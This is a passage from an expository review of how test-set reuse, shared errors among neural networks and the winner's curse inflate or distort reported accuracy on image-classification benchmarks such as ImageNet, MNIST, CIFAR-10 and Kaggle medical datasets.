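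Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching itself was flawed. They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. If you flip each coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match the rigged ones.

About ten workers judged each image, so the measured selection frequency was noisy. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, while the original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. A Flickr image with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore more likely to have reached that figure by luck, and its true frequency was probably lower than that of the ImageNet image it was matched with.

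Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old ImageNet images and 80.7% for the new ones, although earlier measurements had put the new set slightly ahead. When they estimated how models would score if the true frequencies matched, the average drop in accuracy from the old images to the new shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. In the same estimate, each point gained on the old images carried over as 1.01 points on the new ones, down from 1.13.

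This partly fills the gap in the evidence that Recht and colleagues left. Any constant loss from overfitting on ImageNet can account for at most the remaining 3.6 points, which also include the effects of any other differences between the two test sets. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate overfitting from these other effects.

Labels also explain some of the original drop. Top-1 accuracy accepts one label per image, even if the picture shows a desk, a screen and a coffee mug. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had three people review every distinct answer that 72 models gave on 40,683 old and new images. They counted an answer as right if it described the picture. Under this scoring, the models still lost 5 to 8 points on the new images, but their ranking barely changed.

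In the same study, five people who had trained for the task labeled 2,000 of the images. Each person's scores on the old and new sets were within one point of each other. The best network fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, despite having trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The new images are thus harder than the old ones for networks but about equally hard for careful people.

### The lost MNIST digits

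A rebuilt test set always leaves some doubt about whether the new images match the old. MNIST allows a cleaner check because its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 disappeared. Yadav and Bottou (*Cold Case*, 2019) reconstructed the missing digits from the original government collection of handwriting, refining their processing until their copies of the published digits matched almost pixel for pixel. No one had ever tuned a model on the recovered digits.

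| Model | Error on the published 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| LeNet-5, an early CNN | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best ensemble of CNNs | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Errors were consistently a little higher on the recovered digits. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "test set rot" exists but is "far less severe than feared". The models ranked almost the same on both test sets, and the best ensemble stayed best. The ranking is less reliable close to the ceiling, though. VGG-11 beat ResNet-18 by four digits on the published test set but trailed it slightly on the recovered one.

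Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings hold up better than scores when a test set is reused. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. The more classifiers researchers compare this way, the stronger the evidence each comparison needs, but this lead would remain significant even as one of 4,545 comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's error rate is half a percentage point either way, which is too wide to tell the two classifiers apart.

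The calculation assumes that researchers fix the comparisons in advance, so it understates the risk when they choose comparisons based on earlier results. It also applies only to leads that are significant before any correction. The 9-to-4 split between models A and B in the previous section is not significant even in a single comparison.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions have a built-in test for overfitting. The organisers usually split the test data at random into a public part, used for a leaderboard that competitors can consult throughout, and a private part, used once to decide the winner. Since both parts come from the same source, overfitting should make public scores higher than private ones.

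*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compares the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the metric, the two scores were nearly equal. The exception did not use a random split. The scores also agreed in the busiest competition, which drew more than 35,000 submissions.

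The most heavily tuned entries are the most likely to have overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions separately. Among the four busiest accuracy competitions, public scores were about a point too high in one and about a point too low in another.

They then calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce gaps as large as those observed. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions. This is consistent with mild overfitting, but the evidence is weak because the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many competitors used the same software libraries.

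Five competitions had much larger average gaps. One was the competition with the faulty split. The others had very little test data: one public set held 90 examples, two private sets held 100 and 209, and another test set came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The brain-tumour test sets, with 613 and 1,600 images, are far below that.

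Kaggle's Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that they were "deeply surprised" by this result and that they consider leakage the more serious problem. An effect of as much as one point is small compared with the differences between generations of models. But near the ceiling, where papers report gains of a tenth or two of a point, it could be several times the size of the claimed improvement.

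### Why reuse does less harm than it could

Researchers have less room to overfit the test set than the attacker with random lists. Recht and colleagues point out that the usual training methods, applied to one fixed training set, can produce only a limited range of models. Similar networks also make many of the same mistakes, so choosing the one with the best test score gains less from luck.

The number of classes also matters. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that attacks gain less when there are many possible answers, as on ImageNet with its thousand classes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that choosing a model's settings by its validation score misled researchers more often on two-class tasks than on tasks with several classes, though its experiments mostly used tabular data rather than images. By this reasoning,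 a medical test set that separates diseased from healthy scans has less protection than ImageNet.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning on the test set is common and that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every competing model is tuned that way. The rebuilt test sets can't isolate it either, because each published model had received a different, unrecorded amount of tuning.

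### Benchmarks that report many scores

The reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied benchmarks that report several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, and let users choose how to weight them. They asked how many test examples are needed to keep the best score accurate under every weighting while developers submit $k$ models and react to the results.

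For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows like $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions, as it does for models fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows like $\sqrt{k}$. For ten thousand submissions, $\log k$ is about 9 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 100, ignoring constant factors. Between the two regimes, the extra test data needed for adaptive choices grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

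The Ladder's protection depends on records being rare. With one score, a new model earns feedback only if it beats the record. With several, a model can be the best under some weighting without beating any earlier model on every score. Suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. Each is the best under some weighting of the tasks, so each sets a record and earns feedback. More criteria allow many more such records.

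Allouah and Duchi tested this with attacks on four language-model benchmarks that had five to ten criteria. They built thousands of random routers, which sent each question to one of two language models, and combined the most promising routers by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier router had done at least as well on every task.

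The final router ranked first on the reused questions in 95% of trials with the richer feedback, compared with 49% with the single score. It never ranked first on fresh questions. The attacks show that the weakness exists, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters it. They did not test image benchmarks. A leaderboard that ranks networks only by top-1 accuracy is the safer, single-score case. Also ranking them separately by class, hospital or type of scanner would move it towards the riskier case.

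## Similar networks make the same mistakes

Networks that different researchers build for the same benchmark tend to get the same images wrong. This overlap is one reason reusing a test set does less harm than it could in theory, and it makes small differences between networks easier to detect. But a study of ten networks may therefore provide little more evidence than a study of two, and comparing networks cannot reveal the errors they all share.

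### Why studies converge on the same networks

Zuniga, Orozco-Rosas and Picos (2026), in *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection*, followed a procedure common in medical imaging. They took ten CNNs pretrained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, four ResNets and two DenseNets. They trained only the last layers for five epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tuned each whole network for twenty more in steps a tenth as large. They trained all ten on the same 2,500 slices of brain MRI scans, with the same small random rotations and brightness changes and the same random seed.

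The networks sorted 600 test slices into four classes, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Accuracy ranged from 88.2% for MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, to 95.3% for VGG-16. VGG-16 is clearly more accurate than MobileNetV3, but it made only eight fewer errors than ResNet-18. That difference would be statistically significant in the paired test only if VGG-16 made at most two errors that ResNet-18 avoided.

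The ten networks also had the same weakness. Each made between 51% and 79% of its errors by confusing healthy brains with those showing very mild dementia. If errors were spread evenly across the six possible pairs of the four classes, each pair would account for about 17%. Zuniga and colleagues attribute the confusion to how little the brain changes at that stage.

Each choice in this procedure is sensible. Pretrained backbones do much better than untrained ones on a few thousand images, and software libraries supply them ready-made. Zuniga and colleagues fixed the procedure so that they could credit differences in accuracy to the architecture. But their ten networks started from the same ImageNet photographs and learned from the same slices by the same method. They differed mainly in how their layers were connected, which turns out to do little to make their mistakes differ.

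### Measuring shared mistakes

The similarity of two models is the share of test images on which both are right or both are wrong. If the models have error rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected similarity is

$$m_1 m_2 + (1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

The first term is the chance that both are wrong and the second the chance that both are right.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to ResNets and DenseNets, whose accuracy averaged 75.6%. The mean similarity across all 2,145 pairs was 0.85; it would have been 0.62 if the models' errors were independent.

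All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. If 66 independent models were each right 75.6% of the time, the chance that all of them would get a given image right would be about one in 100 million, so we would not expect it even once in 50,000 images.

Mania and colleagues also studied networks from an automatic architecture search on CIFAR-10, in which a program proposes network designs, tests them and uses the results to propose others. Twenty designs picked at random from the search had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and a mean similarity of 97.5%. The twenty highest-rated designs had means of 96.9% and 97.6%.

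### Why raw similarity says little near the ceiling

The CIFAR-10 networks have a similarity of 97.5%, against 85% for the ImageNet models, but any two highly accurate models agree often because both are usually right. Two independent models with 98.5% accuracy would agree on about 97.0% of images, and so would two models with no errors in common.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to measure agreement between two raters:

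$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed similarity and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the similarity expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when two models share as many errors as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

Models A and B from the earlier example made 24 and 19 errors on 1,600 images, and they both misclassified 15 of the images. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 0.3 shared errors (24 × 19 / 1,600) and a similarity of 97.3%. Their actual similarity is 99.2%, so kappa is about 0.69. The table shows kappa calculated with the same formula from the averages that Mania and colleagues report.

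| Models | Accuracy | Observed similarity | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 ImageNet models | 75.6% on average | 85% | 62% | about 0.6 |
| 20 CIFAR-10 networks from an architecture search | 96.8% on average | 97.5% | 93.8% | about 0.6 |
| Models A and B | 98.5% and 98.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 0.69 |

Once we correct for chance, the overlap is about the same on the two benchmarks. The gap between 85% and 97.5% came almost entirely from the difference in accuracy.

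Kappa has its own problems near the ceiling, which Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) examine in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They show that when two models are equally accurate, kappa can be read as a copying rate, as if the second model copied the first on a share $\kappa$ of the images and answered independently on the rest. When the accuracies differ, kappa can't reach 1. Even if all 19 of B's errors were also A's, their kappa would be 0.88. If only one model is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, it is undefined.

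Kappa is also a noisy estimate when models make few errors. The kappa of A and B depends on the 28 images that at least one of them got wrong, and by a rough calculation its 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.85. Klein and colleagues found that kappa also tends to be too low when there are few test images and the models are near the ceiling. They reanalysed published comparisons of how closely vision models' errors match people's, and many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

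### What makes networks agree

Mania and colleagues did not settle why the models were so similar. Geirhos and colleagues had tested sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. CNNs make many mistakes on such images, so their accuracy was well below the ceiling. Pairs from the same family agreed most on average, but pairs from different families also agreed strongly. The highest kappa, 0.79 on the line drawings, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and wiring. The CNNs agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. On the line drawings and the mixed pictures, the CNNs' agreement with people was close to chance.

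Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then trained others, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the rule for updating the weights, the starting weights or the order of the images. Whatever they changed, the kappa between the new network and the original was about 0.7, even when the only difference was random variation in the hardware.

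They suspected the images themselves were responsible. To test this, they gathered eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including a Vision Transformer and CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. Allowing for one exception among the eleven, the models all got 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images right ("trivial" images) and 11.5% wrong ("impossible" images). Only the remaining 42.5% could distinguish the models. People shown one trivial and one impossible image side by side could tell which was which 81% of the time, so the difficulty is visible in the pictures.

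When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa fell sharply, often almost to zero. They concluded that easy and hard images cause most of the agreement and that the networks' decisions are otherwise independent. But part of that drop is an artifact of the removal. With two equally accurate models, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements, and kappa would be −1 by construction. With eleven models the bias is weaker but in the same direction. The experiment shows that the choice of images strongly affects measured agreement, but not that the networks are independent on the remaining images.

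Training data can affect which mistakes a network makes more than architecture does. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a standard ResNet-50 with dozens of other models that had 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that accuracy could not explain the differences. It counted the images on which exactly one model of a pair was right. The count was lowest for copies of the same network with new starting weights, and it rose for networks with different training settings, architectures, training objectives and datasets, in that order.

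They then combined pairs of models, letting the more confident one decide. ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy and ALIGN, a model trained to match web images with their captions, had 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. ResNet-50 did better than a version of CLIP on plants and animals, but worse on man-made objects. Networks therefore usually make similar mistakes partly because of how researchers train them, and a group that wants different mistakes has to change the data or the training objective.

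Some other experiments support this ranking of causes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that classifiers with randomly chosen backbones still made judgements similar to one another's and different from people's. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 networks that had learned many of the same features shared many errors, but so did some networks with few features in common. This fits the idea that some images are hard for almost any network trained on the same data.

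In medicine, *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) examined pretrained backbones that researchers freeze and use to outline organs in scans. Backbones from the same release made errors in the same places much more often than backbones from different releases. For the heart's left ventricle, the overlap between their errors was about 0.4 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing several sizes of one pretrained model is therefore a weaker check than the number of models suggests.

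### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns CNNs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared Vision Transformers with CNNs proposed since 2020, matching them by size and training method. The two groups were equally accurate on average, but the transformers did better on every other quality the study measured, including robustness to unfamiliar images. A leaderboard that ranks only by accuracy would not show this difference.

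Networks with nearly equal scores may also rely on different parts of a picture. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) tested fifteen networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, looking for the smallest set of pixels that let a network keep its answer when the rest of the picture was blanked out. One large ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, needed about 5% of the picture on average, and a large Vision Transformer about 10%, though their accuracies were within a point of each other, at 89% and 90%. The older Inception CNNs needed 23% to 25%. However, the test used mostly blank images, which no network saw in training, and a picture may contain several sufficient sets. The experiment is also better evidence that networks use pictures differently than that they make different mistakes.

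Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of many networks into types. Across architectures, sizes and training datasets, top-1 accuracy strongly predicted what share of a network's errors belonged to each type. Networks may make similar mistakes, but severe errors became a smaller share as accuracy rose, which is an argument for the benchmark.

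Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared networks' errors with people's on pictures distorted to varying degrees. They avoided relying on clear pictures, where errors are so rare that agreement can look high for that reason alone. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, made the most human-like errors. Whether CNNs or transformers came next depended on how strong the distortion was, but the paper's abstract and introduction give opposite accounts of which came next at a given strength. Even the best models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

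Vision-language models also make the same mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested seventeen models from eight families on about 20,000 questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. All seventeen models were right on 41.6% of the questions, and all were wrong on 1.1%. The models' accuracy ranged from 60% to 86%, so the result does not depend on near-ceiling accuracy.

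A similar pattern appears in satellite and aerial images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten kinds of classifier on such a scene, including a transformer-era vision backbone and much older methods. Their scores differed by far more than random seeds could explain, but all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels in one run, and they misclassified 1,156 of those with all five seeds. Almost all of them belonged to two classes that the study found hard to separate by their wavelengths.

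### How similarity protects a test set

Researchers can reuse a test set more often when the models they test are similar. The standard guarantee for testing many models adds up each model's chance of getting a badly wrong score. That sum is too pessimistic if the models make the same mistakes, because a sample of images that overstates one model's accuracy also overstates the others'. If the first model's score is close to its true accuracy, the score of a second model that nearly always gives the same answers must be close too.

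Mania and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose we can pick a few reference models such that every model on trial agrees on at least a share $\eta$ of images with one reference that is no less accurate and with another that is no more accurate. Let $N_\eta$ be the smallest number of references that will do. For $k$ models fixed in advance and $n$ test images, the chance that any score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

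$$2N_\eta\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2} + 2k\, e^{-\frac{n\varepsilon}{4}\log\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{4(1-\eta)}\right)}$$

The first term covers the references. The second covers the models that might differ from their references, and it shrinks towards zero as $\eta$ approaches 1. The sum for a thousand near-copies of ten networks is therefore only slightly larger than the sum for the ten alone.

Mania and colleagues used a tighter numerical version of the guarantee to calculate how much similarity helps on ImageNet. With 50,000 images, the ordinary guarantee allows 257,397 models before the risk that some score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. With a similarity of 0.85, it allows about four times as many. For the CIFAR-10 networks from the architecture search, it allowed ten to twelve times as many.

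The fourfold increase in the number of models gives only a small gain in precision, because the margin of error grows slowly with the number of models. For the original 257,397 models, the margin would shrink only from one point to about 0.95 points. Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, about 100 million models, if they also assume that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent. They acknowledge that real ImageNet models do not fit this assumption exactly.

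These gains apply to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also helps when researchers choose each model after seeing earlier scores, if every model the researchers might have tried is similar to one of a small set of reference models. This is a much stronger condition. They present similarity as one of several explanations, along with those in the previous section, for why reusing test sets does surprisingly little harm.

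Similarity is more helpful when researchers compare two models. Kappa determines $d$, the share of images that count in the paired test:

$$d = (1-\kappa)(1-c_{\text{exp}})$$

A and B disagree on 13 of the 1,600 images, compared with about 42 if their errors were independent. Because their errors overlap, confirming B's lead would take about 6,500 images rather than the roughly 21,000 needed with independent errors. The required number of images is proportional to $1-\kappa$, so a kappa of 0.69 reduces it by 69%.

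This benefit has a limit, because two models can't differ in accuracy by more than the share of images on which they disagree. Mania and colleagues point out that models with a similarity of 85% can still be 15 points apart, which leaves room for years of progress. A and B disagree on 0.8% of the images, so they can be at most 0.8 points apart on this test set. A small change to a familiar network is easy to test partly because the old and new networks disagree on so few images, but that also limits how much the change can improve accuracy.

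### What similar networks cannot show

When ten CNNs all reach about 95% on the same scans, the result seems to have ten confirmations. Bugaud gives a formula, borrowed from survey statistics, for how many independent votes $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which equals kappa when the models are equally accurate. With a correlation of 0.6, ten networks provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred provide less than 1.7 would. Training an eleventh ResNet on the same data by the same recipe therefore adds very little evidence about whether the task is solved, although it may show that the eleventh is faster or cheaper to run.

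Bugaud also measured how shared mistakes affect voting. The best single model answered 86.3% of the questions correctly, and a weighted vote of all seventeen models only 86.7%. Choosing the best of the models' answers to each question would have scored 95.1%, so at least one model had a better answer to many of the questions the vote got wrong. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Five of the seventeen models came from one family, so their shared errors counted five times.

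Similarity matters most to a user who consults a second system as a safeguard. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven commercial and research systems that interpret medical images and text on 32 unusual patient cases. On average, two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of cases, against 66.8% expected if their failures were independent, which gives a kappa of about 0.23. This is far lower than for CNNs trained on ImageNet, although an estimate from 32 cases is very rough. Yet all seven systems failed the same 11 cases, and all missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. The study concludes that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion".

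A leaderboard doesn't reveal such failures, because an image that every model gets wrong lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The paired test leaves out the 15 errors that A and B share, even though a model that corrected them would gain 0.94 points, three times B's lead over A. On ImageNet, the images that all 66 models got wrong were 4.7% of the total, more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on the leaderboard. Researchers can find such images only by examining the models' errors.

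Faults in the test can stay hidden in the same way. Zuniga and colleagues split their brain scans by slice, not by patient, so a network may have been trained on some slices of a scan and tested on others. They note this and argue that their ranking of the ten networks is still valid because all ten used the same split. Even if the ranking is valid, all ten accuracies could be too high, and the networks would agree just as closely.

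## Why papers report top scores, and what selection does to them

Ten networks that share most of their errors will usually differ by only a few correctly classified images. Researchers still pick one as the winner, and later papers cite its score as the state of the art. Authors have strong reasons to produce such winners and several ways to do so. Even when every author is scrupulous, the highest of many similar scores tends to overstate that network's true accuracy.

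### Why a new method has to win

Reviewers decide which papers the leading conferences accept, and they often ask for a new method to beat earlier ones. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe comments that every machine-learning researcher eventually receives: the authors did not test on a particular dataset, or their method is "not SOTA [state of the art] on dataset Z". Researchers respond by choosing safe, familiar benchmarks. A completely new approach then struggles at first, because it must compete with older methods that many people have carefully tuned. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) describes similar expectations in feature selection (choosing which input variables a model should use), where reviewers often seem to equate a strong contribution with beating nearly every rival. Both papers describe their authors' experience of peer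 review and do not measure it.

A top score is also easy to advertise. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026), the position paper that checked ten leaderboards, also examined abstracts at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share that mention "state-of-the-art" often exceeded 30%, though the share that claim a record is probably lower, because some abstracts may only compare a method with the state of the art. Oh adds that authors who hedge their conclusions are at a disadvantage, because conferences do not penalise claims that go beyond the evidence.

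Negative results tend to stay unpublished. The best counts come from other fields, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects several. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. They found that 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. An author whose new network comes second on CIFAR-10 has the same reason not to publish.

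These pressures push many researchers towards the same few datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that research communities had concentrated on fewer datasets over time, and that a small number of elite institutions had produced many of the most popular ones. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by Moritz Hardt, co-author of the Ladder paper, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10. Concentration makes scores easier to compare, but it also means that each record is the best of a very large number of attempts.

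### Choices that favour the author's own method

Authors can often find a comparison that their new method wins. Dehghani and colleagues show how much the winner depends on the choice of dataset, using the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which tests how well pretrained networks learn 19 image tasks from a few examples each. The tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and structured scenes in which a network must, for example, count objects or judge distances.

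Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models by their average score on all 19 tasks and by their average on each of the three groups of tasks. Each group had a different best model. The researchers also compared the overall ranking with the ranking on each task, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged about 0.60 and was negative for some tasks. Several papers could therefore test the same 32 models and each truthfully report a different winner.

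*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* found that proposed methods win less often in papers that use more datasets or compare against more rival methods. Choosing favourable datasets and rivals would produce this pattern, but even without such selection, a method is less likely to beat ten rivals than two.

The choice of split also matters on a small dataset such as the Figshare tumour images, where several teams made their own. With about 613 test images, the measured accuracy of a network with a true accuracy of 98.5% has a standard error of about 0.49 points. An author who tries five random splits and reports the best score gains about half a point on average.

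Authors can also choose which metric to report. Møllersen and Holsbø (2026), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, cite a 2016 contest to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. The order at the top of its leaderboard changed completely depending on which of five performance measures was used.

Authors can also choose the random seed. Model A made 24 errors on 1,600 images, and by Jordan's rough formula, its error count would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 across training runs with different seeds. The best of ten runs would make about five fewer errors than a typical run, and model B's lead over A was also five errors.

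Authors may also tune their own model more carefully than its rivals, or tune it on the test images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* identifies well-known code that tunes on the test images. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular software library, scores the network on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Those images double as the test set, and published code for several well-known vision transformers even calls them the "test" set.

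The same study measured what this practice does to CIFAR-10 scores. It trained eight networks with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and repeated the process 30 times with fresh data splits. Choosing the settings by test score instead of by the score on separate validation images raised the reported accuracies by 0.08 to 0.18 points. These increases were smaller than the standard deviation between repeats, which was 0.21 to 0.29 points. The ranking of the eight networks did not change when the settings for all of them were chosen by test score.

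The result is different when only one model is tuned on the test images. A VGG network averaged 93.58% when tuned without them, just behind a ResNet with 93.61%. Tuning on the test images raised the VGG network to 93.71%, ahead of the ResNet. Across five benchmarks, three of them for text, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival when only they were tuned on the test set, compared with 2 of 40 when every model was. The study tried settings at random, and a search that uses earlier scores to choose new settings could inflate results further.

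Weak baselines have a similar effect. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) gave an AI model, Claude Opus 5, one attempt to build a simple baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks from published papers. On 12 of them, the simple method matched or beat the published deep-learning method. The tasks came from several scientific fields, so the one-third rate is not an estimate for image classification. The result shows that beating the baselines in a paper's own table can be much easier than beating a competent simple method.

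### The winner's curse

Even if no author does any of this, the best score on a leaderboard will still be too high on average, because the top model usually ranks first partly by luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

To see how large the effect is, take $m$ models with the same true accuracy $p$ and test them on $n$ images. Each score equals $p$ plus some luck, whose standard deviation is the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Part of the luck is common to all the models, because some test sets contain more easy images than others. The common part raises or lowers every score together and averages out to zero over many possible test sets. The rest is private to each model. If being right on an image has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two models, the private part has a standard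 deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-\rho)/n}$. The winner is the model with the most private luck, so

$$E[\text{best score}] \approx p + c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Here $c_m$ is the expected largest value among $m$ random draws from the standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Suppose fifty research groups each test one model on the 1,600 Kaggle tumour images, and every model has a true accuracy of 98.5%. The standard error is then 0.304 points, and if the models' errors are independent, the formula puts the expected best score at 99.18%. The formula's bell curve is slightly inaccurate when a typical model makes only 24 errors. An exact calculation gives the top-scoring model about 13.8 errors on average, or an accuracy of 99.14%.

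Real networks share many errors, which reduces the effect of selection. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.69, as those of models A and B do, the expected best score is about 98.9%, or about 18 errors. The winner seems to make a quarter fewer errors than the usual 24, although it is no better than the other 49 models. On new images of the same kind, it would average 98.5%.

The calculation assumes that all the models are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, that the test images are independent draws and that nobody has tuned on them. If some models are truly worse, they rarely win, so the best score is less inflated. Unpublished attempts increase the inflation, because $m$ counts every model that could have become the reported winner. One group that tries fifty variants and publishes the best gets the same boost as fifty groups with one model each. Readers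 seldom know how many variants a group tried.

The winner's curse differs from adaptive overfitting, in which researchers use earlier test scores to design later models. It affects even models that nobody has adjusted after seeing a score, so a hidden test set does not prevent it.

### Correcting a top score for the number of competitors

Møllersen and Holsbø explain the problem with classifiers that guess the results of coin flips. One such classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. Among 1,000 independent classifiers, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. If one does, the leaderboard would show a coin-flip predictor with at least 90% accuracy.

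Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% on 3,000 test examples. The best score averaged 91.7% when the classifiers were independent and 91.4% when they were correlated. Møllersen and Holsbø set the correlation at 0.36, citing the 85% similarity that Mania and colleagues measured among ImageNet models. But Møllersen and Holsbø's own formula for similarity gives a correlation of about 0.59, close to the kappa of 0.6 for those models. With that correlation, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.1 points instead of 1.4.

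Such an advantage can hide real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø considered a new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, far enough above 90% to count as a significant improvement. It would have only a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score among the 1,000 older classifiers.

To correct a published record, they pull every score on the leaderboard toward a common value. They choose the value that would make the expected best score equal the observed best score if the adjusted scores were the true accuracies. In simulations with known true accuracies, this removed between about a quarter and just over half of the bias, depending on how similar and how equally accurate the classifiers were.

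The method gave contrasting results in two real image contests. In a Kaggle contest to identify diseases of cassava leaves, 3,752 teams classified about 15,000 test images. The winner scored 91.3%, and no other team's score fell within the winner's margin of error, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. In a melanoma contest, the organisers ranked teams by the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen melanoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. The winning score was 0.949, and the correction reduced the estimate of the best true performance to 0.899. That reduction is probably too large, because the calculation treats the teams as independent. The scores were still noisy, however, because fewer than 2% of the images showed melanomas.

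In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on language-model leaderboards. Their method needs every model's result on every task. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it repeatedly draws a random sample of 268 tasks and ranks the models again. It then measures how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks, and scales the excess down to account for the benchmark's full size. Each sample includes all the models' results on the same tasks, so the method preserves any correlation between their errors.

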